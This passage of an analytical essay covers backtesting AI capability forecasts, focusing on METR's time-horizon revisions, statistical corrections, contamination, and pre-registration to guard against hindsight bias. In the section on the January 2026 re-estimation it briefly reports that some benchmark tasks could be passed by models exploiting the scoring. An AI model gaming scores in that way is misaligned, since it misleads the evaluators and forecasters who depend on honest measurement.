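Researchers had described this effect well before 2025. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed "post-training enhancements" such as prompting methods, tools and scaffolds. They converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a fivefold gain equals one year of growth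 and a twentyfold gain almost two. They compared published results and ran no experiments of their own. Their figures may also be too high for current models, because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools.

### METR's January 2026 re-estimation

METR's first time horizons, now called TH1, used 170 tasks. The January 2026 edition, TH1.1, uses 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. It redefined 27 of the changed tasks, revised the estimate of how long a human takes on 13, and did both for the other 13. METR mostly changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the scoring, and tasks with scoring errors. It also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the tests, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

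METR re-ran only 14 of the 33 models with TH1 estimates. Some models were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that lets a model call tools. METR also skipped models that had been far from the frontier at release, since they were unlikely to affect the trend.

The post compares old and new values for these seven models:

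| Model | TH1, minutes | TH1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Measured time horizons fell for the old models and rose for the recent ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raised annual growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold. People use such figures to judge how soon much more capable systems will arrive. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January update, treated growth of about tenfold a year as a sign of short timelines to artificial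 general intelligence, with a median of three years.

METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak reassurance because, as METR also explains, the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two editions share most of their tasks. The two trends since 2023 also use slightly different sets of models, because METR re-ran fewer of them.

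The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days. But METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used the old ones in both trends. The time horizons of the old GPT-4 models fell by a third to over a half on the new tasks. If those of the three earlier models had fallen by as much, the long-run trend would be steeper too. The unchanged doubling time is therefore weak evidence of how the new tasks would have affected the early years.

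### New tasks or new software?

METR changed the tasks and the software in the same edition, but it also ran some models in several combinations. These paired runs vary the testing setup while the model stays fixed. The table shows the time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
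| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

For the first three models, it is possible to split the total change into two factors. The effect of the tasks is the geometric mean of the change under each kind of software:

$$\text{task effect} = \sqrt{\frac{h_{\text{new tasks, Vivaria}}}{h_{\text{old tasks, Vivaria}}}\times\frac{h_{\text{new tasks, Inspect}}}{h_{\text{old tasks, Inspect}}}}$$

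The software effect is calculated the same way, with the roles of tasks and software exchanged, and multiplying the two effects gives the total change. For o3, the new tasks raised the time horizon by 37% and the new software lowered it by 8%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither changed it by more than 4%. For GPT-4o, each lowered it by about 26%, although this split is rough because the new-task figures are rounded to whole minutes.

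METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the revisions. This holds for o3 but not for GPT-4o, and on the old tasks the software alone changed individual models' estimates by between −35% and +34%. Much of this variation may be noise, since METR compared success rates task by task and found statistically significant differences for only two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. METR suspects these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts.

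According to a footnote, METR tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew the model. A change of software therefore can't explain why the model's estimate fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, one of the largest revisions. The remaining possible causes are the tasks and chance variation between runs. The post reports no paired runs for GPT-5, so nobody can tell how much of its 55% rise came from the change of software.

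In their re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. All the GPT-4 estimates lie in that range, where a small change in a model's success rate can probably change its time horizon a lot. The fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may therefore reflect only a modest difference in performance, though it looks large on a logarithmic chart. It still matters for a backtest because these estimates are near the start of the trend since 2023 and help set its slope.

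### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the statistics. The correction needed no new runs, since it changed only how METR turned successes and failures into a time horizon. For each model's success curve, METR should have chosen the time horizon $h$ and the steepness $\beta$ that make the observed results most likely. Until March, METR instead maximised

$$10\,\ell(h,\beta) - \beta^2,$$

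where $\ell$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits. The second term is a form of regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters from becoming extreme. Here it penalised steep curves and so made every curve a little too flat.

The effect on the time horizon depends on where most of the data are. Take a strong model that solves 90% of one-hour tasks. With a curve through that point, the time horizon is

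$$h = 60 \times 9^{1/\beta}\ \text{minutes}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this gives 9 hours, and at a flatter $\beta = 0.9$ it gives 11.5 hours. The curve has to match the success rate on short tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Flattening has the opposite effect for a weak model that solves only 10% of one-hour tasks. Its curve has to match the low success rate on long tasks, so the time horizon drops from 6.7 minutes to 5.2.

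The real correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. It generally raised the 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which METR predicts a model will succeed 80% of the time. When METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February, its 50% horizon was about 14 hours 30 minutes. The correction lowered this to 11 hours 59 minutes, although nobody had run the model again. A forecast dated 1 March has to use the larger figure, even though METR now knows it is wrong.

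The corrected value was still very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned that the human times for longer tasks are more likely to be guesses. In TH1.1, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's March analysis found that 80% of such guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates in a noisy set are usually too long, which tends to exaggerate the time horizons of the strongest models. The analysis suggests that correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's figure by 25–40%, though that range is very uncertain.

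Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Opus 4.6's estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. He says this did much to make progress look as if it was accelerating. Because the uncertainty interval is so wide, he argues, the acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. A backtest that uses the jump as a known outcome should therefore include the interval.

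### The November 2026 suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the TH1.1 tasks "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could solve almost all of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the replacement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds some tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

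The earlier tasks had clear success criteria that a program could test, but two of the new exercises involve work that an automatic checker can't judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

In a backtest, the November results are a new vintage with their own knowledge date. If judgement tasks count towards a time horizon, the horizon measures something slightly different, and a model's value can fall even though the model has not changed. Models that METR has run on both suites are the most useful evidence, because only their results can separate the effect of changing the tasks from a change in the models.

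News coverage can also substitute a later figure for an earlier one. Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months, but that plot, from March 2025, showed it doubling about every seven months. Four months is close to the faster pace that METR later estimated for models since 2023. A tester who used the article's doubling time for a forecast dated 2025 would give the forecaster a growth rate from the following year.

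### Frozen inputs and declared outcomes

A common-sense rule for backtests is that inputs must stay as they were at the forecast origin, but the outcome may come from a later, better measurement if the tester declared this beforehand. METR's revisions can be used to test both parts of this rule.

At the end of 2025, METR's estimates gave a doubling time of about 165 days since 2023, which implies 4.6-fold growth over the next year. With the figures released a month later, the forecast would have been 6.9-fold growth, or 50% higher. Almost none of that difference comes from new models. A backtest that included the January figures would therefore give the forecaster a faster trend than the data published by the end of 2025 showed.

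The argument for the second half is that the forecaster had not seen any measurement of the outcome, so using a better one gives the forecast no advantage. A better measurement also makes the forecast's error less noisy. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times its point estimate on the old tasks and 2.3 times on the new ones.

But a better measurement can come in different units. Imagine a forecast from mid-2025 that the best model in November would have twice o3's time horizon. On the old tasks this meant $2 \times 94 = 188$ minutes. The best model turned out to be Claude Opus 4.5:

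| How the tester scores the forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks throughout | 188 min | 289 min | 1.54 |
| Frozen forecast, new outcome | 188 min | 320 min | 1.70 |
| Ratio to o3, both on the new tasks | 2.0 | 2.64 | 1.32 |

The middle row follows the rule to the letter and gives the harshest verdict, because it measures the forecast with one set of tasks and the outcome with another. So the rule needs an addition. The tester has to state the forecast in a form that survives a change of test, or convert the outcome back to the old scale with the help of a model $A$ that has both measurements:

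$$h_{\text{converted}} = h_{\text{new}} \times \frac{h_{A,\text{old}}}{h_{A,\text{new}}}$$

The conversion is rough. For Opus 4.5, it gives 299 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the link, 249 with o3 and 206 with GPT-5, while METR had measured 289 minutes on the old tasks. The tester should therefore choose the linking models before seeing the results, and preferably use several.

Mixing old and new values can change which model appears to lead. On the old tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led GPT-5 by 173 minutes to 138. The January update gave GPT-5 a new value of 214 minutes but had none for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was added on 3 February, according to METR's log. For those few days, a table with the latest value for each model would have put the older GPT-5 ahead.

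A forecast by Cotra shows why the declaration has to come early. On 14 January 2026, about two weeks before TH1.1, she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. METR regards TH1.1 values above 16 hours as unreliable, so they can hardly be used to locate the outcome within her range. The longer tasks in the November suite might make that possible, but they did not exist when she made the forecast. By March, Cotra thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. A scorer who picks the suite only after seeing the values could make the miss larger or smaller.

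The declaration should also cover elicitation. If a forecast concerns what agents can do by January 2026, testers should measure the outcome with elicitation methods that were public by then, even if they run the tests later.

### What a new test cannot repair

Many old models are no longer available to run. METR could test o1-preview and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks only because it did so before OpenAI withdrew them. Saved records of old runs help with some problems. If a task was scored wrongly, a tester can score the saved answer again. Correcting a mistake in the statistics, such as the one METR fixed in March, requires only the old successes and failures. But saved records can't show what a retired model would have done with a new tool or on a new task.

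Contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or answers, is harder to detect. It can also give newer models an advantage, since a 2026 model may have been trained on public questions from 2023, while a 2023 model can't have been trained on questions written in 2025. Running both models on the same test under the same conditions does not remove that advantage.

METR checked for this by recalculating time horizons after removing the 34 public tasks from its set of 228. Most 50% time horizons changed by 5–10%, in either direction. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of its gains over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a group of five long machine-learning research tasks. Its success rate on one of them rose from 0% to 100%.

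Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other optimisation tasks, which resemble those in RE-Bench. METR's analyst therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. That explanation seems plausible, but if five tasks can change a time horizon that much, even a small amount of contamination in the long tasks could too.

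Finally, "the same setup" is hard to define. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, fixes problems that cause spurious failures, and later checks whether the model had a large enough token budget (the amount of text it may process). This gives models similar but not identical help. An identical setup would simplify the comparison but could penalise models that behave unusually. With tailored setups, the result depends on how hard the testers tried, and they have more reason to try hard with a new model than with a three-year-old one.

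### Do today's tests suit today's models?

More generally, the common-setup series can exaggerate progress. People write tests that today's best models can nearly pass, build scaffolds around the way those models call tools, and train new models on similar work. An old model may then fail because it doesn't follow the expected format, even if it could have solved the problem.

METR's paired runs provide a small check. If new software favours newer models, the ratio between a newer and an older model should be larger in Inspect than in Vivaria:

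$$R = \frac{(h_{\text{newer}}/h_{\text{older}})_{\text{Inspect}}}{(h_{\text{newer}}/h_{\text{older}})_{\text{Vivaria}}}$$

On the old tasks with GPT-4o as the older model, $R$ is 1.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.3 for o3, 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. All four values support the objection, and for Sonnet 4.5 the change of software alone doubled the apparent gap. However, all four depend on the same fall in GPT-4o's result. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the older model, $R$ is 0.8 for o3, 1.3 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.9 for Opus 4.5, with no pattern. The software may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, but there is no sign that it generally favours newer models among those released in 2025.

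The effect of the new tasks is harder to judge. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 lost 35% on the new tasks in the old software. The new tasks may suit recent models, or the old ones may have overstated GPT-4's ability, since METR removed or rewrote some that models could pass by exploiting the scoring. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it lacked rigid criteria for selecting them.

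Another reply is that older models' need for more help should count against them. A model that works in a plain scaffold is more useful than one that needs months of engineering, and by that standard the rise from 33% to 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified is real progress. This reasoning holds for forecasts of what ordinary users will get from AI. Forecasts of the most that experts could achieve should use the best-available series, because the simple scaffold left out nearly half of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do.

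Neither reply addresses the possibility that developers train models for the kind of work that tests can easily check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer and developers have deliberately pushed for improvement. It found none on the second version of WeirdML, which gives models no outside tools and has not been a focus of recent training. That test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change of pace. Still, the result suggests that the measured rate of progress depends partly on which work the test covers, and rerunning old models on the same kind of task can't correct for that.

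A tester can also reverse the comparison by running today's models on tests from 2023, which nobody designed with these models in mind. If the gap between old and new models is just as wide on those tests, the objection is much weaker. But the new models may have seen the questions in training, and many will score so close to the maximum that the results no longer show the size of the gap.

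## Fixing definitions before looking at the test cases

Restoring old scores and compute estimates keeps later figures out of a backtest, but the tester can still use later knowledge to decide which figures matter. Someone who knows that coding agents improved quickly in 2025 can search the records of 2023 and 2024 for a measure that rose, set a threshold that it crossed in those years, and present the result as a warning that people missed. Every number in such a test may be correctly dated, but the tester still used hindsight to choose the measure and the threshold. The tester therefore has to write down the definitions before looking at the test cases.

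### What an analyst can adjust

A warning indicator involves at least eight choices, and knowing the outcome can influence all of them:

| Choice | How hindsight can get in |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Pick software tasks, because progress there turned out to be fast |
| Threshold | Lower it from 60% to 50%, because the score stood at 55% before the event |
| Window | Measure growth over 6 months instead of 12, because the jump was short |
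| Smoothing | Average several releases together, which removes an early false alarm |
| Benchmark | Drop the tests on which models stalled |
| Event date | Date reasoning models from o1-preview in September 2024 or from the full o1 in December |
| Lead | Accept a warning 14 months ahead when the plan was 12 |
| Success rule | Count an alarm at any time in the previous six months |

An analyst could defend any of these choices on technical grounds and may not notice the bias. Analysts usually recheck their definitions after a disappointing result but rarely after a pleasing one.

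How an event is defined can change its forecast date by decades. In *The Validation Crisis*, a self-published audit of AI forecasts, Saks (2026) cites surveys that asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" and about the full automation of labour. The median dates differed by 60 to 105 years, though these are arguably the same event. He also describes how Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2052 to about 2040 between 2020 and 2022. She had changed the hardware estimate, the weights on different scenarios and the definition of the target, without a rule set in advance. Forecasters should update their views, but anyone who scores them later has to state beforehand which version of a forecast counts.

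### The chance of a lucky find

Suppose an analyst tries 20 independent indicators, all of them useless, and each has a 10% chance of passing the test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

If 20 useless indicators each have a 10% chance of passing a test, two will pass on average. To reduce the chance that any of them passes to about 10%, the test would have to be strict enough that a useless indicator passes only 0.5% of the time.

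Real indicators are rarely independent. If all 20 track the same few models, they tend to pass or fail together, and the chance falls below 88%. But an analyst can easily try far more than 20 variants. Three indicators, three thresholds and two options for each of the other six choices in the table make $3 \times 3 \times 2^6 = 576$ combinations. Many will behave almost identically, but nobody knows in advance how many independent attempts they amount to.

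The success rule alone can greatly change how often an alarm succeeds by luck. An alarm that is on in a random 10% of months succeeds 10% of the time if it has to be on in one particular month. If it has to be on in at least one of the six months before the event, it succeeds $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%, of the time, and with twelve months it succeeds 72% of the time. Real alarms tend to stay on for several months in a row, so the increase would be smaller, but still large.

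Searching through many indicators also makes a success weaker evidence. Suppose an indicator chosen in advance has a 20% chance of being useful, and that useful indicators pass 70% of the time and useless ones 10%. If the indicator passes, the probability that it is useful rises to 64%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a set of 20 indicators contains a useful one. If results are independent, a set of 20 useless indicators produces at least one success 88% of the time, so learning only that something passed can raise the probability that the set contains a useful indicator to 22% at most.

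### The protocol

Five steps keep the search apart from the test:

1. Divide the history into design episodes and held-out episodes. Choose the indicator and all its settings on the design episodes only.
2. Write the definitions and the code that applies them. Run the code on invented data to find mistakes.
3. Put a timestamp on both that other people can check.
4. Run the code once on the held-out episodes.
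5. Publish the result together with every variant tried during the design.

The gap between the two sets of episodes must be at least as long as the lead, so that their outcome periods don't overlap. The episodes should also differ in more than date, so two benchmarks that rose in 2024 because of the same new model count as one episode.

A public registry provides a more reliable timestamp than the dates in a code repository. An analyst who wants to keep the indicator private can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that anyone can later recompute to confirm that the files have not changed.

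The analyst should test the indicator only once. If the analyst adjusts it after a failure and tries again, a useless indicator gets another 10% chance of passing, and over three attempts its total chance is 27%. The analyst can still correct genuine software errors, provided the report gives the results from before and after the correction.

Because few held-out episodes are available, there is a trade-off between screening out useless indicators and keeping useful ones. If an indicator has to pass on two independent episodes, a useless one passes both only 1% of the time. But a useful one that passes each episode 70% of the time passes both only 49% of the time, so the test would reject about half of such indicators.

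The list of variants in the last step should include those the analyst abandoned. Readers can then judge how hard the analyst searched, and other researchers can avoid repeating the search on the same episodes.

### A definition sheet

A definition is complete when two people applying it independently would get the same answer. The sheet below describes a simple alarm for fast progress in one field of AI. Its thresholds are examples, and a designer would set the real ones using the design episodes.

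| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| Name | Benchmark surge alarm, version 1 |
| Forecast origins | The first day of January, April, July and October |
| Data | The best public score $y$ on each eligible benchmark, as known at the origin, in log-odds: $\ln(y/(1-y))$ |
| Eligible benchmarks | Public scores from at least five developers, at least 18 months of history, and a best score from 10% to 90% |
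| Window | The gain over the last 6 months, divided by the average six-month gain over the 12 months before |
| Smoothing | None |
| Alarm | The median ratio across the benchmarks is at least 2 |
| No earlier gain | Set the ratio to 2 if the latest gain is at least 0.25, otherwise to 0 |
| No reading | Fewer than three eligible benchmarks |
| Event and lead | A median gain of at least 1.0 on the same benchmarks over the 12 months after the origin |
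| Outcome data | The same benchmark versions, elicitation methods public by the target date, and scores public within three months after it |
| Missing outcomes | Compute the result twice, once with no gain and once with a gain above 1.0 |
| Success rule | On the held-out episodes, the alarm classifies more origins correctly than the rule "the next 12 months will repeat the last 12" |
| Changes | Any change makes a new version, which needs new held-out episodes |

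The choice of scale can affect whether the alarm goes off. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 4% eighteen months ago, 10% six months ago and 16% today. In percentage points, the latest gain is 6 and the earlier average was 3 per half-year, so the ratio is 2.0 and the benchmark counts towards an alarm. In log-odds, where a gain of 1.0 takes a score from 50% to 73%, the corresponding figures are 0.54 and 0.49, so the ratio is 1.1 and the benchmark doesn't count. An analyst who hadn't fixed the scale beforehand could choose it after learning what happened next.

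The row for benchmarks with no earlier gain is there for the same reason. Dividing by an earlier gain of zero gives no answer, so without a rule someone would have to decide each case by hand, probably already knowing the outcome.

### Two precedents from economics

The US Index of Leading Economic Indicators combines monthly series that tend to turn before the whole economy does, such as new claims for unemployment insurance, housing permits and share prices. Its compilers have changed the components several times. Anyone who tests the current version on old recessions is therefore testing a list that experts chose later, partly because its components had led the economy in the past.

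In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) forecast industrial production using the index as it stood each month from December 1968 to 1988. The later, revised index had appeared to improve such forecasts, but the versions available at the time did not. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that changes to the index's components explained the difference.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, extended the vintages to October 2002 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They worked for the Conference Board, which publishes the index, so they had an interest in the answer. They forecast a broader measure of the economy, combining employment, income, sales and industrial production. For each of 36 combinations of lead, growth period and number of past values, they compared a forecast from the measure's own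 past with one that also used the leading index.

Over the whole period, the revised index cut the mean squared error by 34% on average and helped in all 36 cases. The index as published at the time cut it by 8% and helped in 33. The index had some value in real time, but about three-quarters of the apparent improvement came from later knowledge.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim then checked whether the choice of components was to blame, using the list from 1989 and its replacement from 1996. If the compilers had picked the new list to fit the past, it should have done especially well on revised data for 1989 to 1996. It reduced the error by 21%, less than the old list's 27%. On real-time data for 1989 to 2002, the new list failed to help in 6 of the 36 cases and the old one in 18. The old list had done well up to 1996, so its failures must come mostly from the years after its replacement. This looks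 more like the old list going out of date than the new one being fitted to the past. However, this tests only one revision, and the two researchers concede that the 1996 list removed two false signals from the record and that they can't rule out some selection.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim attribute their disagreement with Diebold and Rudebusch mainly to the forecasting equation. The earlier study forecast monthly levels and month-to-month changes, while they forecast growth over periods of up to nine months. When they applied the earlier equations to the longer data, they could reproduce the negative result. *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) also found that the index helped to predict growth in industrial production one to six months ahead, over 1989–2009. Whether the index is found to be useful therefore depends on a choice that a definition sheet would have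 fixed. McGuckin and Ozyildirim also reported only 36 of their 48 combinations, those in which the growth period was at least as long as the lead. Their reason is sensible, but a reader can't tell what the results were for the other 12.

The other precedent concerns currency crises, in which a country's exchange rate collapses or its central bank has to defend it at great cost. Economists had proposed several warning models before the Asian crisis of 1997. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable? A Test* (1999), Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo of the International Monetary Fund tested three of them to see how much each would have helped someone using it in late 1996.

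Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart's model used monthly indicators for 20 countries. An indicator gave a signal when it crossed a threshold, and the signal counted as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months. Frankel and Rose estimated the probability of a crash from annual data on about a hundred developing countries. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco studied why some countries suffered more than others after Mexico's crisis of December 1994.

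Two of the three models gave no useful forecasts for 1997. The Kaminsky model was somewhat informative but unreliable. Berg and Pattillo improved it with plausible changes, but they made them after the crisis, so testing the improved version required a later crisis.

This design comes close to the protocol above. Other people had published the indicators, thresholds and crisis definitions before the test cases occurred, so nobody could have tuned them to Thailand or Korea. An analyst could do the same in AI forecasting by taking a rule published in 2023, applying it exactly as written to 2024 and 2025, and reporting the result. The analyst would still be free to choose which old rules to test, and should therefore include every published rule that meets a stated condition.

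### Everyone already knows what happened

The protocol assumes that the designer has not seen the held-out episodes, which is a serious problem for most AI backtests. Anyone qualified to design an AI indicator in 2026 knows about ChatGPT, reasoning models and the rise of coding agents. Such a person can keep the data in a locked file, write and timestamp the definitions first, run the code once, and still have chosen an indicator that fits because they remember the outcome.

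An analyst can make the test much closer to a blind one by moving it to a field whose history they don't know. For example, few people who work on language models could say in which years of the 1990s speech recognition improved fastest, and public evaluations from that time provide dated error rates. But a good result for speech recognition may not carry over to language models, on which developers spend far more. A bad result is also harder to interpret, because an indicator might work only for systems that improve with scale.

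An easier safeguard is to divide the work among several people. One person writes the definitions, another dates the events from reports of the time, and a third runs the code. The person dating the events doesn't know what the indicator showed, so they can't move a date to match an alarm. This prevents adjustments during the test, but it does little about what the person writing the definitions already remembers of the history. If several teams each write their own definitions, the spread of their results at least shows how much the results depend on judgement.

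### Many curves through the same data

Analysts can also report results under every reasonable specification instead of trying to find the single right one. METR's time-horizon data show how widely those results can differ.

In March 2026, METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual logistic curve, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

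The usual curve is sensitive to results on easy tasks. When METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The failures on short tasks had flattened the curve, as METR's statistical mistake had before the March correction.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, about 30% below the headline value. At a doubling time of 131 days, that difference equals about 68 days of progress. A tester who could choose between the two curves after seeing a forecast could make it look about two months more or less accurate.

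The growth of the time horizon over the years leaves another choice open. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis posted on a forum, fits four growth curves to METR's newer set of results. They are a straight line on the logarithmic scale (exponential growth), a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off. All four fit about equally well. But they have very different implications for when the 50% time horizon will reach one month or 125 years, a level that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding:

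| Growth curve | One month, mean | One month, 95% interval | 125 years, mean | 125 years, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| S-curve | Almost never | | Almost never | |

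The straight-line and quadratic fits differ by 10 months for the first level and by more than two and a half years for the second. As the post acknowledges, its stated intervals are also too narrow because it treats the human task times as exact.

A commenter objected that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early years badly. The post's author then added the older models. The four curves still fitted about equally well, although none followed the visible bend in the trend around 2024. These comparisons test the curves on results left out at random, so they don't show how well the curves forecast later results.

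In the same post, the author claimed that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long. Some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and the author argued that an 80% time horizon should describe a task picked at random, including the hard ones. This definition gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with about 15 minutes in METR's original paper. METR's side replied that its curve already includes tasks of every difficulty, and the author withdrew part of the criticism. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% time horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suspects that the two statistical models differ because his relies on tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, while the other also accounts for errors in researchers' guesses.

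So competent analysts can look at nearly the same data and disagree by more than a factor of ten about a quantity with a simple name. A forecast of "the 80% time horizon" means little unless it specifies how the horizon is calculated.

There are 96 ways to combine twelve success curves, four growth curves and two task sets (all tasks or only private tasks). If a warning appears in 90 of them, the choice of curve hardly matters. If it appears in 10, a report that shows only one of those 10 is misleading. The choice of which curves and task sets to include still depends on what someone in 2026 considers reasonable, and all 96 combinations use METR's tasks, so they would share any error that comes from those tasks.

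### Correcting for the search

Statisticians have developed tests that take the search into account. Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, tests whether the best of many methods really beats a simple rule. Let $\bar d_k$ be the average amount by which method $k$ beats the simple rule over $n$ periods. The test statistic is

$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k.$$

The tester then resamples the periods many times, keeping all the methods' results for a period together, and computes

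$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_k^* - \bar d_k),$$

where $\bar d_k^*$ is the average in the resampled data. Subtracting $\bar d_k$ imitates a world in which no method has any real advantage. The share of resamples with $V^* \ge V$ is the p-value. Because the test resamples whole periods, it allows for similar methods that succeed and fail together, which the simple calculation with 20 independent indicators can't do.

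The probability of backtest overfitting, a measure from quantitative finance, is the share of splits in which the variant that did best on one half of the record ranks in the lower half of variants on the other. To calculate it, the tester cuts the record into an even number of blocks, say six, which gives 20 ways to choose half of them. For each choice, the tester finds the variant that did best on those three blocks and ranks all the variants on the other three. If the variants are all useless, the share is about half. A higher share means that doing best on one half predicts doing badly on the other. Saks, who builds trading systems, writes that several of his own strategies looked spectacular in backtests but had a probability of overfitting near 90%.

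Both methods need the results of every variant, including those the analyst discarded. They also need long records, and we learn very little from resampling a dozen overlapping AI forecasts. The second method ignores chronological order, since it sometimes picks the best variant on later blocks and tests it on earlier ones. Neither method can account for variants that the analyst never ran because experience had already ruled them out. For AI indicators, these corrections can expose a careless search, but passing them is weak evidence that an indicator works.

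### Registration, and a prediction that failed

Registering an indicator for future data is the only complete answer to the objection that memory of past outcomes shaped its definition, because nobody can remember an outcome that hasn't happened. But this is slow, since collecting ten non-overlapping forecasts made 12 months ahead takes ten years. It is therefore sensible to register the indicator on the day the backtest is finished and, in the meantime, treat the backtest as a reason to take the indicator seriously.

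Saks gives a small example of registering a prediction before testing it. He adapted a correction from finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio, to AI forecasts. The Sharpe ratio compares an investment's average return with its variability, and the correction lowers it according to how many strategies the investor tried before picking the best. Saks uses the same idea to widen a forecast's interval. He says he registered his prediction before doing any calculation: a well-known forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner would need an interval at least 2.3 times as wide. The calculated factor was only 1.285, which would widen a four-year interval to a little over five years instead of more than nine.

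To his credit, Saks reports the failure at the front of the book and explains that he had set the threshold by intuition. Without the registration, he could easily have presented 1.285 as the finding he expected. The result is still weak evidence, because it comes from one prediction by one author, in a self-published book, about the output of his own formula. The prediction wasn't tested against any AI development, so it can't show whether Aschenbrenner's interval was too narrow. The formula also assumes a stability that AI progress doesn't have, and it depends on how many alternatives a forecaster tried, which Saks himself says forecasters rarely disclose. The 1.285 could be quite different under other assumptions. Registration is also less convincing for a calculation than for a future event, since an author can run the calculation privately before registering a prediction.

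### Language models as forecasters and coders

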